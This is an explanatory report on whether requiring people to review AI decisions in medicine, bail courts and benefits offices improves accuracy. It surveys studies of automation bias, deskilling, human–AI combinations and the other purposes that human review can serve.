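The difficulty of *attitude* is that people start to assume a reliable system is infallible and stop checking it. This complacency tends to be worse when they are also doing other tasks. It is closely related to automation bias, which can lead people to disregard even their own senses. Zerilli and colleagues report that experts are about as prone to these problems as novices and that training does little to prevent them. People are more vigilant with less reliable machines, so they are least likely to properly check the most reliable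 systems, which need review least. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who use AI agents get repeated requests for permission and stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

These habits are more likely to make review useless than harmful. If a doctor accepts every output, both rates are zero and the formula gives the software's own accuracy.

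A reviewer can, however, do much worse with the software than without it. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, and described the results in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Depending on the case, they saw no AI output, an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, AI notes pointing out relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes.

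Participants were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other cases when they saw the most accurate predictions than when they had no AI. With the most misleading predictions, they were 96% to 120% worse than without AI. A 100% drop means they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger drop means they were more worried about the patients who were not emergencies than about those who were.

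Some of the misleading predictions were for cases that nurses found easy without AI. These predictions led the nurses into errors that they wouldn't have made alone, even though their strengths had seemed to make up for the algorithm's weaknesses. A regulator therefore can't estimate how often a reviewer will correct the system by testing him without it, because seeing the system's answer may change his own.

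Explanations did not prevent their errors. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), performance collapsed even when the accompanying data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". This prominent display may partly explain the size of the effect.

Most of the participants were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and they rated their concern instead of approving or changing a decision. The largest figures come from cases where the algorithm was at its best or worst, so they do not show the AI's average effect on performance. The study is good evidence that people adopt a system's errors, but much weaker evidence that they make its correct answers worse, since participants mostly went wrong by following it.

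### When reviewers overrule a system that is right

Review can do harm only if reviewers reject good outputs, and distrust is one reason they do. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 published studies, describes clinicians who dismissed alerts or trusted the system too little. In some studies, clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw the system make an error, even though it was still performing as well as they should have expected. The paper also found reports of over-reliance and related biases in 10 of the studies.

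That reaction could turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one. Suppose the clinic's software is 99% accurate, and the doctor corrects half of its errors but wrongly changes 0.2% of its right answers. His review raises accuracy to about 99.3%. Then the software makes a frightening mistake with one of his patients, and he starts wrongly changing 2% of the right answers. Accuracy with his review falls to about 97.5%, while the software alone is still 99% accurate.

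Dietvorst and colleagues found in experiments that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output. A clinic might therefore let doctors change a system's recommendations so that they are more willing to use it, but each change could make a correct recommendation wrong.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of both kinds of failure. The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. They describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. They edited the system's recommendations so that its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the second ten, 50% on the third and zero on the last. They told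 participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

On the first ten recordings, participants got 81.45% right, but they would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation. On the later recordings they did better than the system, and on the last ten, where it was always wrong, they got 58.33% right. The same participants lowered accuracy when the system was fairly good and raised it when the system was bad, as expected from the formula.

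The formula also gives a rough estimate of how often the reviewers overruled the system. The system was wrong about all of the last ten recordings, so the reviewers' score on those, 58%, is their correction rate. On the first ten, their score means they rejected between 9.5% and 20.6% of the system's right recommendations, depending on how many of them caught its single error. If they caught that error 58% of the time, they rejected about 16%. Their ratio of corrections to false overrides was then less than 4, but reviewers need a ratio above 9 to improve on a system that is 90% accurate.

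This is evidence that review can lower accuracy, but it is less certain how far the findings apply to a working clinic. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, they could not examine the patient, and half of the recordings were abnormal, which would be unusual in routine screening. The first result also comes from only ten recordings. Experienced cardiologists might have rejected fewer good recommendations, although the participants' experience had no detectable effect on the results.

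Schlicker and colleagues also tested a popular remedy for automation bias, making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Half of the participants answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation, while the other half saw the recommendation first. Answering first did not improve performance overall, and on the last ten recordings the participants who did so got 52% right, compared with 65% for the others.

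The participants who answered first also showed how well people did without help. Their unaided performance held steady throughout, but once the system's accuracy dropped to 60% and below, assisted performance was worse than unaided performance. People were abandoning correct answers they had just given. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI, and the researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy made people doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system.

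Only 12.5% of participants mentioned without being asked that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked about changes. A trend is hard to notice for someone who sees one case at a time. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers may detect such failures better by monitoring results across many cases, which is a job for people on the loop.

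### Whether reviewers lose their skill

The last of the four difficulties concerns what Zerilli and colleagues call the *currency* of skills, meaning whether a person's abilities are up to date. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who spends his time monitoring a machine may become an inexperienced one, which researchers now call *deskilling*. A reviewer who was good enough to catch errors when the clinic installed the software might therefore not be good enough a few years later.

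The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. The researchers studied how doctors who were used to this help performed without it. According to The Decoder, they examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four centres, some before AI became routine there and some after.

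Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true decline could be slight or large. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The researchers did not assign doctors or patients to AI at random, so something else that changed at these centres over the same period could explain part of the decline. The study measured how well doctors found growths without AI, which is a different skill from noticing what an AI system has missed. A doctor who gets worse at the first probably also gets worse at the second, but the study doesn't show this.

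Other evidence on colonoscopy is more encouraging. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, treats the findings as a reassuring sign that doctors who use AI detection may learn from it. Doctors could learn or lose skills, depending on how they use the software. A doctor who looks for growths himself and then checks what the AI found gets more practice and feedback than one who waits for it to highlight something.

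If deskilling occurs, it makes a trial of human review hard to interpret. A trial run in the first month would use doctors who had spent years making these decisions themselves, and it might find that they raise accuracy. The clinic would then rely on that result long after those doctors had stopped practising the skill that produced it. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to rotate reviewers and give them work that maintains their expertise. For the urgent-care clinic, that could mean having doctors treat some patients without seeing the software's recommendation, which would also show whether their unaided performance was slipping. But if the software is better than the doctors, those patients would get somewhat worse care so that the doctors could stay fit to review the software's recommendations for everyone else.

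## What studies of human review have found

To find out whether a doctor's review makes the urgent-care clinic's software more accurate, researchers need to measure how often the software is right alone, how often the doctor is right alone, and how often the doctor is right after seeing the software's answer, all on comparable cases. Many studies don't measure the software alone. They can show that doctors are more accurate with AI, which is a reason to give it to them, but not whether adding a doctor's review improves on the AI's own accuracy.

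The doctor's task also matters. At the clinic he has a finished prescription to sign. In most experiments, participants receive advice and then give their own answer. In some, they get a chatbot and decide what to ask it. People may well depart from the AI's answer more often when they have to write their own than when they only have to approve one, so studies of advice are indirect evidence about mandatory review.

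### The 2024 meta-analysis

Much of the case that review makes good AI worse rests on a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together, from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. That loss was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, a measure of effect size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07.

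Hedges' *g* expresses a difference relative to how widely scores vary. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, meaning they typically fall about 10 points from the average, a *g* of −0.23 means that the combination scored 2.3 points lower. Vaccaro and colleagues needed a common scale because some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality. Converting *g* into a number of wrong prescriptions requires knowing how much scores vary on that task.

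The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed them by *g* = 0.46. When the AI alone was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54 (interval 0.37 to 0.71). The argument against mandatory review concerns this second situation, where the loss is clear. People in those experiments still did much better with the AI than without it (*g* = 0.74). As a rough guide, its help closed a little over half of the gap between them and the AI. They followed much of its advice, but would have scored higher by following all of it.

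Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and the same AI accuracy for several tasks. Two of them came out like this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate at both tasks, so people needed the same ratio of corrections to false overrides to improve on it, about 2.7. They exceeded that ratio with the birds and fell short of it with the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging whether to trust the AI or themselves. If so, people who review a system that outperforms them are likely to be poor at choosing what to overrule. This is a hypothesis, however, and a weaker reviewer can still help if he has information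 that the system lacks.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) offer a different explanation in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* From seven clinical case studies, they describe a "dominance trap", in which people are discouraged from correcting an algorithm that performs much better than they do. They also report that a person and an AI together can outperform either alone despite automation bias, provided their errors do not coincide.

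The 2024 results vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average poorly predicts what would happen in any particular hospital or court. Many participants were students or people paid to do small online tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the experiments predate today's leading language models and mostly used simpler systems that sort cases into categories.

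The comparison is also demanding because the researchers chose the better performer after seeing the results. A clinic that must choose before knowing whether its doctors or its software are better might reasonably prefer the combination, which on average did better than people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also say that it may be worth keeping a person who prevents rare but very harmful errors, even if the AI is more accurate overall. Most of their experiments counted every error equally.

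According to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026), Emanuel and his co-authors say in their *JAMA* essay that humans "in (or on) the loop" are likely to worsen AI's performance. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. That is fairly close to having a human in the loop, but not to having a human on the loop. The meta-analysis therefore gives some support to the claim about humans in the loop, but hardly any to the claim about humans on the loop.

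### Later reviews

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover only generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. They draw on 420 papers that share almost no studies with their earlier analysis. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, from 54 experiments, also measured the AI alone. In those, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18.

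So better AI has not eliminated the loss, though its size is uncertain. When Vaccaro and colleagues excluded eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to 0.20. The average also mixes gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, which matter to different people. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so an undetected error in the data is more likely than in a review done by hand.

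The 2026 analysis found that combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled a different part of the task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was far too uncertain to rely on. The newer evidence is stronger but still exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. It suggests that review performs badly partly because the reviewer repeats a decision the AI has already made instead of doing something the AI can't.

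In medicine, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that clinicians performed seven percentage points better with AI than without it, but that fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, and some did worse. Physicians Practice reports that, on average, teams did not outperform AI alone or the better of the clinician and the AI.

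At most, that suggests review is useless, not harmful. The 52-study review therefore supports the *JAMA* essay less strongly than the 2024 meta-analysis does, even though it covers more relevant tasks.

Results also depended on how clinicians and AI worked together. In *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues found better results when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case over to the other. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that, in studies that included AI alone, clinicians with a language model sometimes did better than the model and sometimes didn't. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

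### Physicians with a chatbot

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with or without GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Both groups could use their normal reference sources. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored its full reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

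Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Goh and colleagues estimate the difference at 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, that range rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases directly, it scored 92%. That was an estimated 16 points higher than physicians without it, although the interval runs from 2 to 30 points.

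The physicians who scored 76% were using GPT-4 themselves, not reviewing the answers that scored 92%, so the gap does not show that they made those answers worse. To get the 92% answers, the researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts and pasted in the full text of each case. The physicians typed whatever questions they liked, and almost a third of them had used the chatbot at most once before. Some may have rejected good advice, and others may never have received it because they asked about a single detail. The trial did not measure which of these happened, so its results cannot be used to calculate a false override rate.

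Goh and colleagues warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis without physician oversight. People had already selected and summarised the facts in each case, and nobody had to interview a patient. Still, the trial is good evidence that giving doctors access to a capable model does not by itself give patients the benefit of its abilities.

A later trial used the same cases and gave the physicians a more structured way to use the AI. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested 70 clinicians with a customised version of GPT-4. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%, and those who answered first averaged 82%. With conventional sources alone, clinicians averaged 75%.

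The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of about 90%. Clinicians using the new arrangement came close to that but did not exceed it. Everett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two, but the trial was too small to rule one out. Most of the gap between clinicians and the AI alone in the earlier trial had closed, even though the model was no better. Much of what looked like a limit on physicians' ability to work with AI seems to have resulted from giving them a chatbot with little guidance.

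They also found a problem with having the reviewer answer first. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% of the time when the clinician did. The AI had apparently repeated the clinician's ideas. A doctor may then think a second source has confirmed his diagnosis when he is mostly reading his own opinion. A clinic could avoid this by having the software produce its list before it receives the doctor's.

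*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised study in which physicians saw AI suggestions during a simulated consultation. Their odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.24 times those of the AI alone, with an interval of 0.45 to 3.44. The data are compatible with physicians either substantially improving on the AI's diagnoses or making them substantially worse.

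### Cases in which the person improved the AI's work

Some studies have found that combining human and AI answers gives more accurate results than using either alone. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes one such study, which combined a clinician's diagnoses with a language model's. The researchers pooled answers that people and models had produced separately, so the study did not test what happens when one reviews the other's work. It confirms that clinicians know things that models get wrong. A clinic could use that knowledge by collecting both answers and combining them by a rule, so the doctor would not have to decide when to defer to the model.

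*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* tested review more directly. Physicians revised complete AI drafts of explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive-care unit, and 30 healthcare professionals rated the texts' medical validity. An estimated 85% of the revised drafts would score at least 4, compared with 65% of texts by physicians alone and 53% of unrevised AI drafts.

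The reviewers in this study improved a finished text. But the AI was not clearly better than the physicians, and the study used invented scenarios at one hospital. Editing a text also leaves more room for partial corrections than overruling a diagnosis, since an editor can fix one bad sentence and leave the rest alone. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI created something together than when they chose between fixed options, although the average gain for creative tasks (*g* = 0.19) was not statistically significant.

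### Radiologists

Radiology should be a good setting for combining people and AI, because a radiologist often knows the patient's history and the software may see only the image. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested this with professional radiologists who assessed chest X-rays. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the AI lacked. The predictions were advice, and the radiologists gave their own assessments.

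The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but the contextual information did. Agarwal and colleagues keep both findings in the August 2026 version of their paper. They report that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and mistakenly treated those predictions as independent of their own judgments.

The second mistake, which is easy to make, is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist would put the chance of a disease at 50% before looking at an X-ray. She sees a shadow and raises her estimate to 70%. The AI also estimates 70%. If the AI had relied on separate evidence, combining the two estimates would give about 84%. But if it is reacting to the same shadow, its agreement adds little, and she should stay near 70%. If she combines the estimates anyway, she will be overconfident whenever she and the AI are prone to the same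 error.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case to either a person or the AI than to a person assisted by the AI. This supports the view that review can lower accuracy, but it doesn't support removing people from every case. The cases where a radiologist is most useful would still go to one, who wouldn't see the AI's answer.

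Choosing the right radiologists would not be simple either. Yu and colleagues (2024), working on the same project, studied how AI assistance affected 140 radiologists. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who benefited, and the less accurate radiologists did not consistently gain more. The AI's accuracy did make a clear difference, and radiologists did worse when its prediction was inaccurate.

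### The 461 urgent-care visits

The real urgent-care visits that Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite come from a study by Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system that used software made by K Health. Experts later compared the software's initial recommendations with the physicians' final ones. They rated 77.1% of the software's recommendations optimal, compared with 67.1% of the physicians', and judged 2.8% of the software's and 4.6% of the physicians' to be potentially harmful.

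The physicians had access to the software's recommendations, but Zeltzer and colleagues do not know whether they looked at them. The study would be strong evidence that review does harm if the physicians had read the recommendations and replaced them with worse ones. But a physician who never opened them reached his own conclusion, and in that case the study compares the software with unaided physicians.

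The experts preferred the software's recommendation in 20.8% of visits (about 96) and the physician's in 11.3% (about 52), and rated them equally in the rest. If the physicians had considered the software's advice, they made the recommendation worse nearly twice as often as they improved it. If they hadn't, a physician who read the advice might have improved on it in those 52 visits, but the clinic does not yet know whether that would happen.

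K Health funded the study, and it was not blinded. Both are reasons to repeat it. The most useful change would be to have the clinic's system log whether the physician opened the recommendation before deciding, which would be inexpensive.

### Judges and bail

Courts provide better evidence about overrides, because judges in many places see an algorithm's recommendation and can depart from it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines American judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The algorithm recommended an outcome based on the defendant's record, and the judge had the final say. This is close to mandatory review, because the cases were real and the judges could overrule a ready-made recommendation.

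The researchers used differences in leniency between judges to get around the selective labels problem and estimate how the algorithm would have performed if each judge had not overridden it. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them chose their overrides no better than chance.

The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues offer tentative evidence that this was because they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking details of a case. Broken-leg exceptions therefore do occur in real courts, but most judges seem to see them where there are none.

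This study is the best evidence that overrides by experienced professionals usually lower accuracy. It is also evidence against banning overrides completely. A court that could identify the better judges might let only them depart from the algorithm, or ask other judges to explain what they know that the algorithm doesn't. However, accuracy here means predicting misconduct before trial. A judge who releases a man because he would lose his job and home in detention may be making a defensible decision that counts as a mistake in the study.

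In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues (2023) randomly varied whether a judge received a risk assessment in about 1,900 cases. The assessment gave scores based on the defendant's age and criminal history, along with a recommendation, and the judge decided whether to require cash bail. Receiving the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, 2025) used the same experiment to compare the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm's recommendations, and the algorithm alone. The recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. But the algorithm alone did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge had its recommendations, and would have imposed cash bail more often than necessary. Replacing the judge with a language model also gave worse results.

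The algorithm in the Wisconsin experiment did not outperform people, so the result is consistent with the claim that review harms a system that does. It also shows why it matters to establish first whether the system outperforms people. A county that had read only about the judges who overrode badly might have concluded that its own judge should follow the algorithm, and its bail decisions would have got worse. Angelova and colleagues examined how judges did when they overrode an algorithm, while the Wisconsin researchers compared complete ways of deciding. Both kinds of evidence are useful to a court, but it would need the second kind to decide whether to remove the judge.

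### Breast screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, with more than 105,000 women in southwest Sweden, is the largest randomised test of a person and an AI sharing the work. In the ordinary programme, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. Radiologists always decided whether to call a woman back for further tests.

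The AI group needed about 61,000 readings, 44% fewer than the ordinary group's 110,000 or so. Radiologists nevertheless found more cancers in the AI group, 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000). They recalled slightly more women in the AI group, but the programme correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

The trial's main question was whether this arrangement would miss dangerous cancers. In *The Lancet* in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They counted 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the ordinary group (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out a rate more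 than 20% higher than the ordinary group's. The results met that standard but did not establish that the AI arrangement lowered the rate.

Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the ordinary group. This difference may overstate the benefit, because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers may have been caught years before they would have caused symptoms, which could save lives. Others may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial has not followed the women long enough to tell how many are of each kind.

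MASAI is strong evidence that software can help decide where human attention should go. Halving the number of readers for most women did not lead to more missed cancers, at least within the range the trial could measure. The urgent-care clinic might get a similar gain by sending its doctor the patients with back pain or fever and few others.

The trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the sorting. The AI group differed from the ordinary group in how many radiologists read each image and in what they saw, since the software marked suspicious areas. Radiologists might have found the extra cancers because of the marks even if two of them had still read every image. Separating the two effects would require a third group with sorting but no marks.

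MASAI also did not test autonomous operation, because a radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores. The trial shows that a second reader is unnecessary for most women when software does the sorting. Deciding whether the first reader could be removed too would require knowing how many cancers she finds among the women the software rates as low risk. The trial also used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and a screening programme with less experienced readers might get a different result.

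### From these studies to mandatory review

None of these studies tested the exact rule in dispute, which would require a person to approve each finished decision by a system already shown to be better than people. The bail study by Angelova and colleagues comes closest. In most of the others, the AI advised a person who then made the decision. Those studies probably overstate the harm that required approval would do, because a person who only has to approve a decision can accept it unchanged.

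A reviewer cannot lower accuracy by more than his false override rate, which is the share of the AI's correct recommendations that he changes to wrong ones. On a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI alone outperformed the human alone would be more than 5 points. A clinic would lose that much accuracy only if its doctors wrongly overrode more than 5% of the software's correct recommendations, which it could check in its own records before changing any rule. The bail judges show, though, that professionals do sometimes override the recommendations they are given.

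The older results are a less reliable guide to newer AI, because human review could now do either more harm or less. A doctor who didn't make GPT-4's diagnoses worse might do so with a much better model. But doctors have also had several more years to learn when to trust AI, and the contrast between the trials by Goh and Everett suggests that how they use it can matter as much as which model they use. The generative AI results from Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people and AI together still do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Those results don't include a direct estimate for a system that is right 99% of the time. A researcher studying such a system would need thousands of cases just to find a few dozen errors for reviewers to catch or miss.

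Written cases leave out some of what a good reviewer contributes. The physician and the model in Goh's trial read the same text, so the physician could not notice that the patient was short of breath or had stopped taking her tablets. Agarwal's radiologists improved when they received information that the AI didn't have, and a doctor who speaks to patients gets such information all day. But Goh's physicians also spent nearly nine minutes on each case and knew that someone would grade their answers. A doctor working through a queue of prescriptions late in the afternoon is likely to be less careful. Experiments with written cases may therefore underestimate what reviewers know and overestimate how much attention they pay.

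*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that studies usually measured performance on a task over a short period and seldom measured outcomes for patients or health systems. The MASAI trial is unusual because it tracked which women later developed cancer.

To test human review directly, the urgent-care clinic could randomly send some of the software's finished prescriptions straight to the pharmacy and the rest to a doctor for approval, then follow both groups of patients. The clinic could start with simple bladder infections, where a wrong drug usually does little lasting damage, and have a doctor contact every patient after two days. The results would reflect what the doctor learned from talking to the patient, how often he signed without reading, and whether his overrides helped anyone. The trial would have to be large, because good software makes few mistakes and a doctor who signs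 nearly everything changes few prescriptions.

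## What human review is for besides accuracy

Suppose a benefits office's AI system refuses a woman's application for a disability benefit. Tests have shown that the system decides claims correctly more often than any official does, but she still wants a person to hear her. The third premise of the argument against human review is that accuracy is its only purpose. If that is true, the office has no reason to agree, because a hearing is unlikely to improve the decision.

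The office could respond by having an official review every decision before it takes effect, or hear an appeal from anyone who asks for one. It could also name an official who answers for the system, publishes its results and can suspend it, but does not look at individual claims.

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop might play. The person may correct wrong outputs or take over when the system breaks down. They may also explain decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, take responsibility, or slow the system down. The remaining roles are to show that somebody has done something about automation, to keep people in work, and to help the public use the system.

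An official who corrects errors must be able to change the outcome. One who explains decisions must understand how the system reached them, but doesn't need the power to change them. One who absorbs the blame only has to be there. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to specify which role they intend the reviewer to fill. They also warn that professionals who want to keep their jobs can easily claim they are needed to catch errors. Protecting jobs may be a legitimate aim, but it benefits the reviewer rather than the claimant.

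### Explaining the refusal

The claimant may want to know why the system refused her claim. Without reasons, she can't tell whether to accept the decision or how to contest it. Having an official review every decision doesn't guarantee that she gets those reasons, because the official who approved the refusal may understand it no better than she does. If he invents a plausible reason afterwards, she may waste her appeal arguing against that instead of the real one.

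Huq points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that software can sometimes explain an algorithm's output better than a person can. He adds that the state often gives no reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. To give claimants reasons, the office mainly needs a system that can identify the facts behind each refusal. If the letter says a claim failed because the claimant's records show she can walk 200 metres, she can check whether that is true, no matter whether a person or software wrote the letter.

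### Being heard

Some people think that letting software make an important decision about a person is disrespectful in itself because it reduces her to her data, and that a human decision is more dignified simply because a human made it. Crootof and colleagues describe a weaker and perhaps more palatable version, in which a human reviewer matters because of what he allows her to do, such as dispute how the system describes her or add something it left out.

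On the weaker view, reviewing every decision does little for the claimant, because the official checks her file before the refusal reaches her and she never meets him or gets to say anything. An appeal would give her the hearing she asked for. Having a named official would do so only if he also agreed to see her.

Huq doubts that human decisions are more dignified than a machine's. In a busy welfare office, an official might judge the claimant in a few minutes, take a dislike to her, or make her discuss her failings with a stranger. Some people would rather deal with a machine. He mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. This is a good reason not to force a hearing on everybody, but it doesn't justify refusing one to someone who asks, and appeals on request let each claimant choose.

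The official who hears a claimant needs some power to change the result, or the hearing may seem pointless. But he may then make mistakes. Suppose the system decides 10,000 claims and gets 200 wrong, including 100 wrongful refusals. Of the people it refused, 300 appeal, and 60 of them were wrongly refused. A careful official grants 40 of those 60 appeals and 24 of the other 240. A lenient one grants the same 40, plus 60 of the other 240. For comparison, suppose an official who reviewed all 10,000 decisions would correct half of the errors and wrongly change 2% of the right decisions.

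| Arrangement | Wrong decisions in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| No review | 200 |
| Official reviews every decision | 296 |
| Appeals to a careful official | 184 |
| Appeals to a lenient official | 220 |

Appeals do less damage than universal review because the official sees only 300 cases, and the AI got a larger share of them wrong. Even the lenient official, who restores 40 benefits and wrongly grants 60, does more good than harm if refusing a disabled person is more than 1.5 times as bad as paying someone who doesn't qualify. The office could also have the official record any new facts and run the claim through the AI again, so that the claimant talks to a person but the AI still makes the decision.

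A claimant may want an exception to the rules, even if the system applied them correctly. Suppose she applied a week late because her mother was dying, and the rules say that late claims fail. Huq argues that nobody has a right to mercy, and that where the law lists the only facts that count, anything else she says is irrelevant. That is true of a deadline with no exceptions. But if the law lets officials waive the deadline for good reason, the office would need a person, or some other way of exercising that discretion. Testing the system's accuracy would not settle whether it should make that decision, because there may be no single correct answer to test it against.

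### Public acceptance

A fair hearing may also make people more willing to accept a decision that goes against them. The psychologist Tom Tyler and his colleagues found that people who think officials have treated them fairly are more willing to comply with the law, although Huq notes that other researchers have challenged this evidence. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate as AI became more involved. But their views depended far more on whether someone had collected the data for that decision or a third party had compiled it. If the same is true of benefits decisions, the office might gain more public trust by no longer using data bought from third parties than by adding a reviewer.

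Public acceptance can determine whether an accurate system stays in use. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate. An office that wants to keep an accurate benefits system therefore has a practical reason to offer hearings, even if they correct few mistakes.

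### Answering for the decision

Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer may fairly bear responsibility if he has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. An official who has to approve 300 claims a day doesn't have the time. A named official in charge of the system could meet all four conditions when making decisions about it. He could see its error rates, pay for improvements and switch it off. But he couldn't answer for the refusal of a particular claim unless somebody had looked into it, so the office would also need an appeals process.

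Naming an official is not enough if nobody can challenge him. Laux recommends designing human oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. His principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting their terms, and letting people challenge those decisions in court. At the benefits office, the named official might serve for three years, publish his reasons for keeping the system running, and have to defend them before a judge.

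### Slowing the system down

Requiring a person's approval can be useful because it makes a decision slow and expensive. In Huq's example of armed drones, a military may carry out fewer strikes if a human has to take part in each one. Similarly, a benefits system that can reassess every claimant at almost no cost might start doing so every week. Requiring an official to approve each benefit cut would limit that.

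A slow decision helps people when the state is about to take something away from them, but not when they are waiting for money to pay their rent. The office could also create a delay without a reviewer, by limiting reassessments to one a year and giving people 30 days' notice before stopping a payment. A named official could enforce both rules without reading any claims.

### Huq's alternative to a human decision

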